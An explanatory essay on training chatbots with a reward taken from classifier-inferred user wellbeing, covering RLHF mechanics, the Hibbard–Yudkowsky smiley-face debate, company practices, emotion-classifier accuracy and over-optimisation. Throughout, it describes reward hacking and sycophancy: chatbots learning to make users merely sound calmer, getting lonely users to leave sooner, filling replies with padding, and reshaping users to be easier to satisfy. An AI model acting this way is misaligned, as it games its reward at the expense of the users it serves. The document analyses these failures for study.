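# What goes wrong when inferred user wellbeing is used as a training reward

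## The idea of rewarding a model for users' wellbeing

Wellbeing is how well a person's life is going for them, including how they feel now. A company could try to train its chatbot to improve users' wellbeing. To do this, the company would need to estimate how each user is doing, and the easiest evidence to get is the conversation. It could run a classifier (a model that assigns a label or a probability to a text) on what users type, turn the output into a score, and reward the chatbot when the score goes up.

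Suppose someone opens a chatbot at one in the morning, two days after a breakup. They write that they can't sleep, they keep rereading old messages and the whole thing was their fault. A classifier scores their wellbeing at 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Forty minutes later they write that they feel calmer and are going to bed, and the score rises to 0.6. The difference, 0.4, becomes the chatbot's reward for that conversation. Over many such conversations, training makes the chatbot more likely to give the kinds of replies that came before large gains. These numbers are invented, but researchers have already trained dialogue systems on the emotions of simulated users, as in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) and *RLVER* (2025).

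### How a reward changes a chat model

A chat model builds its replies by assigning probabilities to possible next words and choosing from them. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a rule for choosing replies. Developers first train it to predict huge amounts of text, then to imitate good example answers. The next stage, reinforcement learning, uses rewards. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it, the developer gives the model a prompt, has it write responses, rates them, and adjusts the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

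The model learns from high-rated replies without being told what was good about them. If the high-rated replies to heartbroken users tend to open with sympathy, the model will open with sympathy more often. If they also tend to be short, or to take the user's side against the ex, the model will do those things more often too, even if nobody wanted it to.

People can't rate millions of replies by hand, so developers usually train a second model to do it. This is the reward model, and the usual recipe is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the version that *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers, annotators see two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. The reward model learns to give each answer a number such that the numbers predict the choices. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, takes answers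 with scores a and b and puts the probability that people prefer the first at

1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

If two replies have equal scores, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers either one is 50%. A reply that leads by one point has about a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that leads by three has about a 95% chance. Once the reward model fits the annotators' choices well enough, it replaces them and can score as many replies as training needs.

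A wellbeing reward fits into the same training process. The classifier's score either replaces the reward model's score or is added to it. But an annotator in RLHF judges a reply they can see, while the wellbeing score estimates a person's state, and the chatbot's replies are only one influence on that. The user in the example might be calmer at 1:40 because the conversation helped, because a friend called, or because they were tired. They might also not be calmer at all, and have said they were to end the conversation politely.

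The score is a proxy, meaning a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. Most useful measurements are proxies, and they work as long as they rise and fall with the real thing. Training can weaken this link because it favours whatever raises the score. Raising the reward in ways that don't serve its purpose is called reward hacking, and a model can do it without intending to. For example, if cheerful changes of subject reliably lead to cheerful last messages from users, the model will learn to make them.

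### What a text classifier could detect

What the score is meant to measure depends on what wellbeing is, and philosophers have three main accounts. On the first, a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasant feeling rather than pain. On the second, it goes well to the extent that people get what they want, whether or not they feel anything when they get it. The third identifies wellbeing with flourishing, which includes friendship, health, knowledge and the use of one's abilities, and which Aristotle connected with acting well. The three agree in most ordinary cases, but they can differ. Someone who goes back to a partner who treats them badly may feel wonderful that night and have exactly what they wanted, and still be worse off by the standard of flourishing.

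The position paper *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) does not choose a theory of wellbeing, which seems sensible, but it does hold that how people feel in the moment is an incomplete and sometimes misleading guide. For example, a woman in labour may be extremely happy despite great pain, and a smoker may enjoy a cigarette but despise the habit.

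At best, a text classifier detects the pleasant and unpleasant feelings that people put into words. It is less able to detect whether users' preferences are satisfied, because users sometimes say what they want, but events that would satisfy them, such as an apology or a job offer, mostly happen outside the conversation. Flourishing also happens outside the conversation, over months. A classifier can detect a user's report of it but can't verify that report.

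Text conveys only limited information even about feelings. Hume AI, a startup whose software measures emotional expression in voice, face and language, claims in *Emotional intelligence for any application* that its error rate in inferring video bloggers' mood is 2.4 times lower when it uses expression as well as words. The exact ratio deserves little weight because it is a vendor's figure for its own product, but it is easy to believe that expression improves accuracy.

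### Why anyone would want this

The case for a wellbeing reward starts from the flaws of the alternatives. Consumer software has long relied on measures of engagement, such as time spent, messages sent and days active, but people spend a great deal of time on things that do them no good. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI rejected time spent and clicks as measures of success and wrote that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also said that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign of usefulness. Someone who came back every night for two months to talk about the same ex would score very well on that measure, even if the conversations weren't helping.

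Asking users whether they liked the answer has a different weakness. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it pleased users with unwarranted agreement or praise, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause this, and that user feedback had probably amplified it because such feedback can favour agreeable replies. The small group of users who tried the model before launch had liked it, which shows that users' approval can miss sycophancy.

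Anderson and colleagues think the problem is general. Ratings come at the end of a turn or session, but the outcomes that matter in a hard period of someone's life (less regret, a repaired friendship, progress towards a goal) appear weeks later, if anyone measures them at all. Training then comes to favour whichever signal is plentiful. They propose that providers offer an opt-in mode designed for long-term wellbeing.

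A classifier that infers wellbeing is at least aimed at how the user is doing, and it can score every conversation without a questionnaire or a six-month wait. It can do this only because it uses nothing but the conversation, so it has the same short horizon as a thumbs-up rating. A developer could also run it on the user's chats a month later, which would help if the user is still chatting then.

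### Hibbard's proposal and the smiling faces

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed the idea in a magazine column, *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001). To make very intelligent machines safe, he wanted to give them values instead of rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which he thought were ambiguous and would leave loopholes for a super-intelligent machine to find. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines, which would be "positively reinforced when we are happy and negatively reinforced when we are unhappy."

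Swap the faces for text and this is the breakup example: train a classifier, fix it in place, and use it as the reward.

Hibbard suggested that the machines should also learn to predict future happiness, and that the reward could include measures such as health and wealth. He warned against reducing everything to one number such as average happiness, since a machine could raise the average through the deaths of unhappy people. His model was a mother's love for her children, in which her energy goes where it is needed. He also thought it dangerous to build machines that want human company, and proposed rewarding them when people want to be with them, so that they would try to attract people without forcing themselves on anyone. That reward is close to the return rate that chat companies now track.

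The best-known objection came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. On a mailing list in May 2003, he argued that such a reward would be satisfied by "euphoride", an imaginary bliss drug, or by quintillions of tiny mannequins, and that the machine would appear to work until it had the power to produce them. Hibbard (2003) replied that this described a crude stimulus-response loop, whereas an intelligent mind would predict long-term effects and come to associate human happiness with family, freedom and friends, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. As evidence, he said that he valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

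Three years later, in a draft book chapter, Yudkowsky put the objection in its famous form when he asked whether the galaxy would end up tiled with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this scenario contradictory because it assumed a machine clever enough to control a galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face.

Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories* (2008), answered that telling two pictures apart is easy, but deciding which category a new picture belongs in is hard. If the training data has smiles marked positive, and frowns, cats and boats marked negative, a rule that counts molecular smileys as smiles fits every example, and so does a rule that excludes them. People know which rule they meant, but that knowledge isn't in the data. He illustrated this with a story, which he said might not be true, about an army neural network that perfectly sorted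 photographs of hidden tanks, including photographs held back from training, but failed when the Pentagon tried it. The tanks had all been photographed on cloudy days, and the network had learned to detect clouds. Yudkowsky added that even a perfect smile-detector would not make the proposal work, since a powerful enough machine could fix people's faces into permanent smiles.

Hibbard had a point that an intelligent system is unlikely to mistake a smiley for a happy person. A present-day language model can explain the difference, and a classifier built from one is unlikely to confuse the two. His reply is weaker because the knowledge has to be in the classifier, which sets the reward regardless of what the chat model can work out about the user. The chat model might accurately represent that a user is only being polite, but if the classifier scores politeness as relief, training still makes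 such endings more common. Making the chat model more capable does not fix this and could make it worse, because a more capable model can find more ways to raise the score.

In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), Hibbard declared the smiley-face argument moot but conceded what he called the true error, that the machine would maximise its reward by modifying humans to make them easier to satisfy. By then he had changed the target from visible happiness to "long-term life satisfaction", which is a far better measure but has the same problem.

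This part of the old debate is the most relevant to chatbots. A chatbot can't rewire a face, but one that talks to the same person every night for a year can plausibly change what that person expects from other people, or how they describe a bad day. Someone who has come to expect very little is easy to satisfy. Finding out whether this happens in practice would take evidence, since the argument shows only that a better classifier would not rule it out.

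### What companies do now

No company appears to have published an account of training a production chat model using a classifier that infers users' psychological states from their text conversations. Several have come close in different ways.

Replika, an app that gives each user a virtual companion, sometimes shows users the question "How does this conversation make you feel?" They can answer better, the same or worse, or swipe the question away. The company tells users that their answers help to train its AI, but doesn't explain how. These answers are self-reports, so no classifier has to infer how the user feels.

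Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, imagined measuring human happiness, or more narrowly loneliness, depression and anxiety, and training all the models to optimise for it, in a 2023 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Creating Compassionate AI with Replika's Eugenia Kuyda*. "We already do it to a certain extent," she said. She went on to describe measuring how people feel after conversations, so the remark is poor evidence of training on inferred states.

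Slingshot AI launched its mental-health chatbot, Ash, in July 2025. According to the company's press release, *Slingshot Launches Ash, the First AI Designed for Therapy*, Ash improves through reinforcement learning on "immediate and longer-term signals" from the conversation. *Training Ash, Slingshot AI's foundation LLM for psychology*, an undated case study by Slingshot's cloud provider, Nebius, describes the reward in more detail. The largest weight goes to a model trained on thousands of comparisons by clinical experts. A second part draws on real sessions and combines user ratings, returns to the app and "nuanced linguistic cues". A general-purpose language model supplies further scores. The linguistic cues may well include signs of how a user is feeling, but Nebius does not specify them, and it describes this second part as capturing engagement, which a wellbeing reward was meant to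 replace.

Hume AI has come closest to explicitly describing users' wellbeing as a training reward. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Hume CEO Alan Cowen on Creating Emotionally Aware AI*, recorded in late 2023, Cowen said that people's reactions in video, over minutes, hours or days, could serve as reinforcement to teach a language model to produce language that makes people happier. He called optimising for wellbeing over time "basically the solution to the alignment problem", the problem of getting AI systems to do what is good for people. In March 2024 the company announced a voice product, in *Hume Raises $50M Series B and Releases New Empathic Voice Interface*, that "learns from users' reactions to self-improve by optimizing for happiness and satisfaction." In the same announcement Cowen spoke of learning directly from "proxies of human happiness". Hume was thus describing its own commercial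 product as having users' inferred state as a training target. The product used voice rather than text, and Hume did not say there how it computed the reward or whether users became happier. In January 2026 Cowen and several of Hume's engineers moved to Google DeepMind under a licensing agreement, as eWeek reported in *Google Pulls Top Talent From AI Voice Firm Hume AI* (2026).

Cowen acknowledged that reactions are not conclusive. He told his interviewer that the gold standard would be to know, over years, whether a system improves somebody's life, and that the lack of such data hinders testing of these models. He proposed starting from existing records of human interaction and letting the model keep learning once people were using it.

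## How a classifier infers psychological state from a conversation

OpenAI has built classifiers that pick out emotional cues in ChatGPT conversations. It made them for research, but a developer who wanted a wellbeing reward would probably start with something similar. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, describes the design and includes the prompts, so readers can follow how a conversation is classified from start to finish.

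### From a conversation to a set of flags

The set, EmoClassifiersV1, has 25 classifiers. Each is a prompt built around a single question, which a large language model (LLM) must answer with yes, no or unsure. For the Seeking Support classifier, the question is whether the user is "actively seeking emotional support or comfort from the AI assistant". Some prompts add typical phrases, such as "It's easier to talk to you than to my friends" for users who prefer the chatbot to people. Under the shared instructions, the LLM should ignore fiction the user wants help writing and answer no if there is no emotional content. It may also answer no if a message is too short to judge.

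Five broad classifiers run first, each on the whole conversation. They cover loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and possible dependence on the chatbot. The other 20 are narrower and detect things like a user sharing a personal problem or the assistant using a pet name. Each narrow classifier is linked to one or more broad ones and runs only if at least one of those is positive. Otherwise its result counts as no. This saves a lot of computing, since most conversations with ChatGPT have little to do with emotions, but it also means the narrow classifiers can't catch what the broad ones miss.

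For the user who wrote at one in the morning after a breakup, the vulnerability classifier would probably come out positive, so the narrower classifiers under it would run on each message in turn, with the earlier messages as context. A message in which the user blames themselves for the breakup should count as sharing a problem, but one about feeling calmer and going to bed probably shouldn't. The developer then has a record that the conversation contained a personal problem and perhaps a request for support.

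To turn these flags into a wellbeing score such as 0.2 or 0.6, a developer would have to decide how much each flag counts and whether it raises or lowers the score. For example, someone who asks for support at one in the morning may be in trouble or may be dealing with trouble sensibly. Eight of the 20 narrow classifiers also depend at least partly on the assistant's messages, so a chatbot could change their results just by changing its own wording.

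The risk of a false flag can also grow with the length of a conversation. In a month-long trial that OpenAI and MIT ran as part of the project, a conversation counted as positive on a narrow classifier if any one message did. Under that rule, if a classifier wrongly answers yes to 1% of messages and the errors are independent, a conversation of 10 messages has about a 10% chance of a false flag, and one of 100 messages has about a 63% chance. For ordinary ChatGPT traffic, the researchers instead ran each classifier once on the whole conversation.

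Phang and colleagues recognised this bias and worked out a correction. It gives the probability that a random sample of K messages from the conversation would include at least one positive message, where K is the length of a standard conversation. If a conversation has N messages (at least K), of which m are positive, the corrected score is

1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K),

where C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K messages from N. With K set to 10, one positive message out of 100 scores 0.1 instead of 1. The correction lowered the scores of the heaviest users relative to everyone else's, because they tend to have longer conversations, but the general pattern stayed the same. The published results use the uncorrected rule because it is simpler to interpret.

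### How well the flags have held up

OpenAI checked each classifier against a small internal set of example conversations, but the paper gives no error rates for this check. The paper also compares the flags with survey answers from about 400 users who chatted mostly in English. Users who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend tended to have more flagged conversations, which is some evidence that the flags pick up something real. But the survey covered attitudes to ChatGPT, such as whether users would be upset to lose access to it. It didn't measure loneliness or depression, so it doesn't show whether the loneliness classifier finds lonely people.

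The trial offers a better test, because its 981 participants filled in standard psychological questionnaires. People who reported more loneliness at the start showed more emotional cues in their conversations, and people with more active social lives showed fewer. The researchers saw no similar pattern for emotional dependence or problematic use, two of the five things the broad classifiers are meant to detect.

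Flag rates also depend on who is talking. In a sample of 398,707 conversations, most of the classifiers were positive 3 to 10 times as often in voice chats as in text chats. This is probably because people who want an emotional conversation choose voice. When the trial assigned people to voice or text at random, it found no clear evidence that voice made them show more emotional cues.

Phang and colleagues present the classifiers as a way to describe patterns across many users, and warn against treating them as precise measures of individual interactions. That is reasonable for research, because a comparison between two groups still works if a classifier over-flags both equally.

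A classifier has to meet a higher standard when its output is used as a reward, because the reward applies to one conversation at a time and changes what the chatbot does next. Random errors are tolerable because they mostly average out over millions of conversations, though they slow training. Errors that depend on the chatbot's behaviour are the harmful ones. Suppose a conversation's reward drops if the classifier detects loneliness in any one message. Shorter conversations then have fewer chances of being falsely flagged, so the chatbot can raise its reward by getting lonely people to leave sooner.

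### Emotion words and reported feelings

Even a classifier that made no mistakes about the text could be wrong about the person's psychological state. The obvious way to check is to ask people how they feel around the time they write or speak.

Much of the older research relied on LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a program that counts words from lists of positive and negative terms. Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019), in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window…*, drew on four studies in which young adults reported their feelings throughout the day. These reports and the emotion words in the participants' Facebook posts did not predict each other. Simulations with more data did show a relationship, but in three of the six models it ran in the opposite direction from the one expected. Human judges' ratings of the posts consistently predicted how people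 felt, so the posts contained information about feelings that the word counts did not capture.

*The Language of Well-Being* (Sun et al., 2020) found much the same in speech. For a week, 185 students wore a device that recorded snippets of their conversations, and they reported their emotions four times a day. Counts of positive and negative words had no significant relationship with how the students felt. Observers who listened to the recordings did better. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, their ratings of the ups and downs in a student's emotions matched the student's own reports at 0.37 for positive emotion, but only 0.16 for negative emotion. The lower figure is discouraging for a wellbeing classifier, whose most important job is to notice when somebody feels bad. A classifier that reads only text would also lack the tone of voice that these observers could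 hear.

Word count predicted positive emotion better (0.20) than any of the emotion lists did. Students either talked more when they were happy or were happier when they talked more. A classifier could use word count, which might improve its accuracy, but a chatbot trained on the classifier's scores would learn to keep people talking.

Word counts are a crude method because they can count "I'm not happy" as positive. Better text analysis doesn't fully solve the problem, since people's wording also responds to things besides their own feelings. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) used data from millions of Facebook users and found that rain changed the emotional content of people's status messages and those of their friends in cities where it wasn't raining. The friends may have caught the mood or only picked up the tone, and posts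 alone can't show which. The same ambiguity arises when a chat user gradually starts to sound like a calm and upbeat chatbot.

### Language models against self-reports

An LLM should be closer to a human judge than to a word counter, since it takes account of whole sentences and their context. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 American social media users to upload their own posts and mark which of 27 emotions each one expressed, or mark it as neutral. Other people and five LLMs, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then labelled the same 729 posts. The study scored labellers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of their labels that matched the poster's with the share of the poster's labels that they found. The LLMs averaged 0.40 and the human labellers about 0.30.

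The models did better than people, but neither did well. Both did consistently badly on some labels, including relief, which earns the reward in the breakup example.

The 0.40 score may not be a ceiling, because choosing among 28 overlapping labels is much harder than telling a good mood from a bad one, and today's models are far more capable than the ones tested. On the other hand, the writers labeled the emotions they thought their posts expressed, sometimes months after writing them. Inferring what they felt at the time is a different task, and presumably a harder one for an outsider.

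Language models infer wellbeing much better when people are asked about it and answer in their own words. Kjell, Sikström and colleagues (2022), in *Natural language analyzed with AI-based transformers predict traditional subjective well-being measures*, found that such models' assessments of written answers agreed with standard rating scales almost as closely as is theoretically possible. But chatbot users are mostly asking for help with tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet, rather than answering questions about their wellbeing.

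*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to a real wellbeing score. It used 187,093 ChatGPT conversations from 766 people who had also filled in the PHQ-8, a questionnaire on symptoms of depression over the previous two weeks. About a quarter of the people scored at or above the threshold for moderate symptoms, and the researchers tried to identify this group from their language alone.

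Sehgal and colleagues' best model was only slightly better than chance, and they concluded that it was too weak for screening. Given one random person above the threshold and one below it, the model would rank them correctly 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the people it flagged, 34% were above the threshold, compared with 25% of the whole sample. It missed just over half of the people above the threshold.

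A modern classifier would probably do better, since this model used word categories and a simple statistical method and couldn't follow what people were saying. Many of the conversations may also have taken place long before the two weeks that the questionnaire covered. But the histories suggest a limit that a better model can't remove. Among people with more symptoms, on average only 5.7% of conversations were about mental health, compared with 3.1% for everyone else. A depressed person's request for a packing list may show no sign of depression, but a system that scores every conversation still has to score it.

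Accuracy can also vary between groups of users. In the study by Li and colleagues, the half of the human labellers who shared the author's age group, gender and race scored 0.32, while those who differed on at least two of these scored 0.28. LLMs also did slightly better when told about the author's background. The clearest difference was between human readers, so this is only indirect evidence about classifiers, but classifiers are often trained on people's labels. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) acknowledges that the EmoClassifiers research covered only English conversations and US participants, so it can't settle how much accuracy varies between groups. If a classifier is bad at recognising distress in some group, it will also be bad at recognising when that distress lifts, and a chatbot trained on its scores will receive less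 reward for helping those people.

### Change within a conversation

In the breakup example, the reward depended on how much the score changed between the beginning and the end. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) measured a very similar change. Out of about 4.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic identified the 2.9% in which people sought things like personal advice, counselling or companionship. Where the user had sent at least six messages, an LLM rated the sentiment of the first three and the last three on a five-point scale, which Anthropic converted to numbers from −1 to +1. Excluding roleplay, conversations on average ended slightly more positively than they began, though the most common result was no change.

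The prompt for this rating appears in Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025). It instructs the LLM to ignore what the user is talking about and rate only the surface emotion. For example, "I feel such peace thinking about death" should count as positive. This tracks tone consistently, which is all Anthropic wanted, but it would be a very poor measure of wellbeing.

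Anthropic tested the rater on public collections of labelled text. It correctly classified 92.4% of film reviews and 67.6% of tweets. For the tweets, it had to choose between positive, negative and neutral, and the highest known score was 73.4%. These results are respectable, but they don't measure whether the writers were doing well, since someone can love a film during a very bad week.

Anthropic wrote that its analysis captured only the language people used, not their emotional states, and that it couldn't tell whether any improvement lasted or whether the conversations led to dependence. In a footnote, it added that users may describe a problem in their early messages and then discuss it in more neutral terms. That alone could produce a positive change in the measurements even if the conversation didn't help the user. For example, someone who describes a fight with their sister and then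 spends twenty minutes on the wording of an apology will sound calmer by the end, even if they feel no better.

In *GenAI-DBT*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the same kind of change and also asked people about their mood. They randomly assigned 45 Chinese university students to practise mindfulness skills for 30 days with a general chatbot, with static web pages, or with a chatbot built around dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT), a treatment for people who struggle to regulate their emotions. The students picked one of five emojis to show their mood before and after practising. In the two chatbot groups, a sentiment model also scored each student's first and last messages in a session. Both measures ran from 0 to 10.

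| Average change during a session | DBT chatbot | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of the student's messages | +4.28 | +1.59 |
| Mood the student reported | +0.61 | +0.14 |

The difference in sentiment between the chatbots was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but the difference in mood was not (p = 0.23). The median change in reported mood was zero in every group.

Two people scored a sample of the messages without knowing which chatbot they came from, and their scores agreed closely with the sentiment model's, including on how much the sentiment had changed. So the students' writing did become much more positive. One possible reason is the structure of the DBT exercises, in which the chatbot collects details about the student's situation, guides them through a skill and gives feedback. A first message about a stressful week and a last message about a finished exercise would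 produce a large gain in sentiment almost every time.

Only 27 students in the two chatbot groups finished this trial. Their reported moods did lean the same way as the sentiment, and a larger study might find a real difference in mood. Five emojis are also a coarse measure, so the two rows of the table aren't strictly comparable. Still, a reward based on sentiment would have strongly favoured the DBT chatbot, even though the students themselves barely reported a benefit.

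### Rare states

Some of the states that matter most are rare, and this makes even an accurate classifier unreliable. Suppose 2% of users are in crisis, and a classifier catches 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of everyone else (its specificity). Out of 10,000 users, 200 are in crisis, and the classifier flags 180 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 9,800, which is 490 people. Of the 670 flags in total, 180, or about 27%, are correct.

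Raising the specificity to 99% would make about 65% of flags correct, but a stricter threshold usually misses more of the people who need help. The original assumptions were already generous. The precision and recall that Sehgal and colleagues reported imply that their model wrongly flagged about a third of the people below the threshold. With similar error rates and a state that affects 2% of users, only about 3% of flags would be correct.

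If a trained person reviews every flag, 27% may be good enough, even with about three false alarms for each real crisis. But nobody reviews the flags in training. If the chatbot is rewarded whenever a flag goes away, most of the available reward comes from the 490 people who were never in crisis, such as someone quoting grim song lyrics or a nurse asking about overdoses. The chatbot could cut the number of flags by almost three quarters by getting all of them to change their wording, without helping anyone in crisis.

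## How the score becomes a reward and why the two come apart

Suppose a developer has turned the classifier's flags into a wellbeing score and wants to train a chatbot to raise it. The classifier scores what users write, but in the usual training process the chatbot writes new replies to old conversations, and no user responds to them. So the developer needs a reward model that predicts the score from the conversation so far and the chatbot's next reply. (Meta has trained a chat model in a similar way on predicted "love" reactions.) Errors enter at each of three steps: labeling past conversations with the classifier, fitting the reward model to those labels, and training the chatbot on the reward model's predictions.

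### From past conversations to a reward model

The labels are noisy, but random noise does less harm than one might expect. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller ones on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. In one version, they added enough randomness to reverse 33.6% of the labels, but the benefit of extra data still followed nearly the same pattern. The wrong labels were mostly on close calls and didn't favour any particular kind of reply. But a classifier that mistakes politeness for relief makes the same mistake every time, and more data only teaches the reward model to copy it more reliably.

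Another error comes from dividing one score among many replies. If a user feels better after forty minutes, the score doesn't show which of the assistant's messages helped. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) tried to solve this problem using 1,656 recorded video conversations between people, which averaged 159 turns. Afterwards, participants rated how positive or negative they had felt. Given the transcript, a language model divided one person's rating among the other person's remarks so that the parts added up to the total. A small reward model then learned to predict these parts from the text, and a chatbot trained on its predictions did better in human evaluations than chatbots trained with earlier methods.

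A wellbeing reward would need a similar process, but with inferred ratings instead of self-reports. The data contain only one rating for about 80 remarks, so the language model has to estimate which of them mattered. It will plausibly attribute most of the rating to remarks that sound supportive, whether or not they helped. Scoring every turn separately avoids this problem but may work worse. *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* (2024) found that rewards based only on moment-to-moment signs of emotion did significantly worse than methods that divided up a rating of the whole conversation.

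Few conversations involve a crisis, so a developer might repeat the ones flagged as crises in the training data to make sure the reward model learns from them. This also repeats the classifier's false alarms. In the earlier example with 10,000 users, the classifier raised 490 false alarms and missed 20 real crises, so about 5% of its labels were wrong. If the developer repeats the flagged conversations until they make up half of the data, about 37% of the labels are wrong, nearly all because of false alarms. Most of the examples that teach the reward model what a crisis looks like would then come from users who weren't in crisis.

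### The training objective

The last step trains the policy. In the standard form, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here x is the conversation so far, y is the policy's reply, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that reply. E is the average over the training conversations and the policy's replies to them. The reference policy, π_ref, is usually the chat model before this stage.

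KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. It is the logarithm of the ratio of a reply's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference, averaged over the policy's replies. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and large if the policy often writes replies that the reference would almost never write. β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. In practice, the reward usually arrives once, at the end of a reply, while the penalty accumulates token by token (a token is a word or part of a word).

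The policy that maximizes this objective is found by multiplying the reference model's probability for each reply by e^(r/β), then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference model ends 1% of its replies to unhappy users by asking them to name something they are grateful for, and that doing so raises the predicted score by 0.3. The optimal policy would do this in 17% of its replies to these users with β at 0.1, and in 80% with β at 0.05. These figures are the same whether the exercise comforts people or only gets them to type something cheerful.

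### Five ways the average can rise

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) traces reward hacking to compression. A reward reduces everything people care about to one number, so very different behaviours can earn the same reward, and training tends to find the ones that are easiest to produce.

Some notation, invented here for illustration, shows what this means for a wellbeing score. Let w be a user's actual state, e what the user writes, and a what the assistant replies. The classifier's score is f(e, a), and the developer tries to raise its average over the users who are present in the data. Since w isn't an input to f, it can affect the score only through what people write. The average can rise in five ways:

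1. Users' state w improves and stays improved. The person with the breakup recovers sooner than they would have otherwise.
2. w improves briefly, or at a later cost. The person sleeps well tonight, but after two months they can't get to sleep without the chatbot.
3. What users write (e) changes while w does not. The person stops mentioning their ex because the chatbot always responds with the same breathing exercise.
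4. The assistant's own words (a) raise the score. Calm, warm replies make the whole conversation look calmer to the classifier.
5. The average covers different users. If eight people score 0.7 and two score 0.2, the average is 0.6. If the two unhappy people leave, it rises to 0.7, though nobody feels any better.

In practice, a change in the score will usually mix several of these. The training objective doesn't favour lasting improvement over the others, and training can change a policy's wording much faster than a user's life can improve.

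*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) describes an early experiment that trained small chatbots on rewards computed mostly from what people typed, including its sentiment, its length and the number of times they wrote "ha". The bots also earned a reward for asking questions. Without a KL penalty, a bot raised its reward through its own words, by asking a question in every turn and filling every message to the maximum length with near-nonsense.

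With the penalty, the bots wrote plausible English but became more cheerful and supportive. One responded to "hey, what's up?" by saying it was happy that the user was not alone. These bots drew more of the rewarded reactions from people than the chatbot did before this training, but people didn't rate the conversations any higher.

However, when Jaques and colleagues trained a separate bot on each reward, the one trained on users' sentiment got the best ratings of all eight. It averaged 15.4 out of 35, against 13.0 for the bot trained on users' upvotes and downvotes, which were too rare to be very useful. The margins of error overlap and only 90 people took part, but the result suggests that expressed sentiment is a useful signal even though it can be exploited. Today's chatbots wouldn't start producing nonsense so easily. The drift towards cheerfulness is the more relevant finding, because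 it happened with the penalty in place.

### Over-optimisation

Training against a proxy often improves performance on the true goal at first. Over-optimisation means continuing past the point where that performance starts to fall. Measuring it requires a score for the true goal, and asking people to judge every reply is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used the scores of a large "gold" reward model as the true goal. They trained smaller proxy models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised replies against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

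They used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n replies and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The other method was reinforcement learning. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score, counted from zero at the start, closely followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The numbers α and β come from fitting the curves to the data, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient. Roughly, α describes how much optimisation helps early on, and β describes how quickly that benefit declines as optimisation continues. Larger proxy models had a smaller β.

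For best-of-n, the KL divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, and the curves use this value. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

| Replies to choose from (n) | KL | d | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

Choosing the best of 147 replies by proxy score gives a better result than choosing the best of 6, but choosing from 22,000 is no better than choosing from 6, and with 24 million the whole benefit is gone. The proxy score rises throughout the table, so a developer who looked only at that score would see steady progress.

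Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall in the true score. If the true score and the noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy score is real, so the true score still rises. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to replies unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy learns to score longer answers higher, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than people want. A wellbeing reward could do the same with reassurance, which may help in the amounts a normal chatbot gives but become useless or harmful at five times that amount.

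Developers can't avoid the problem by skipping the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve that describes overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preference data.

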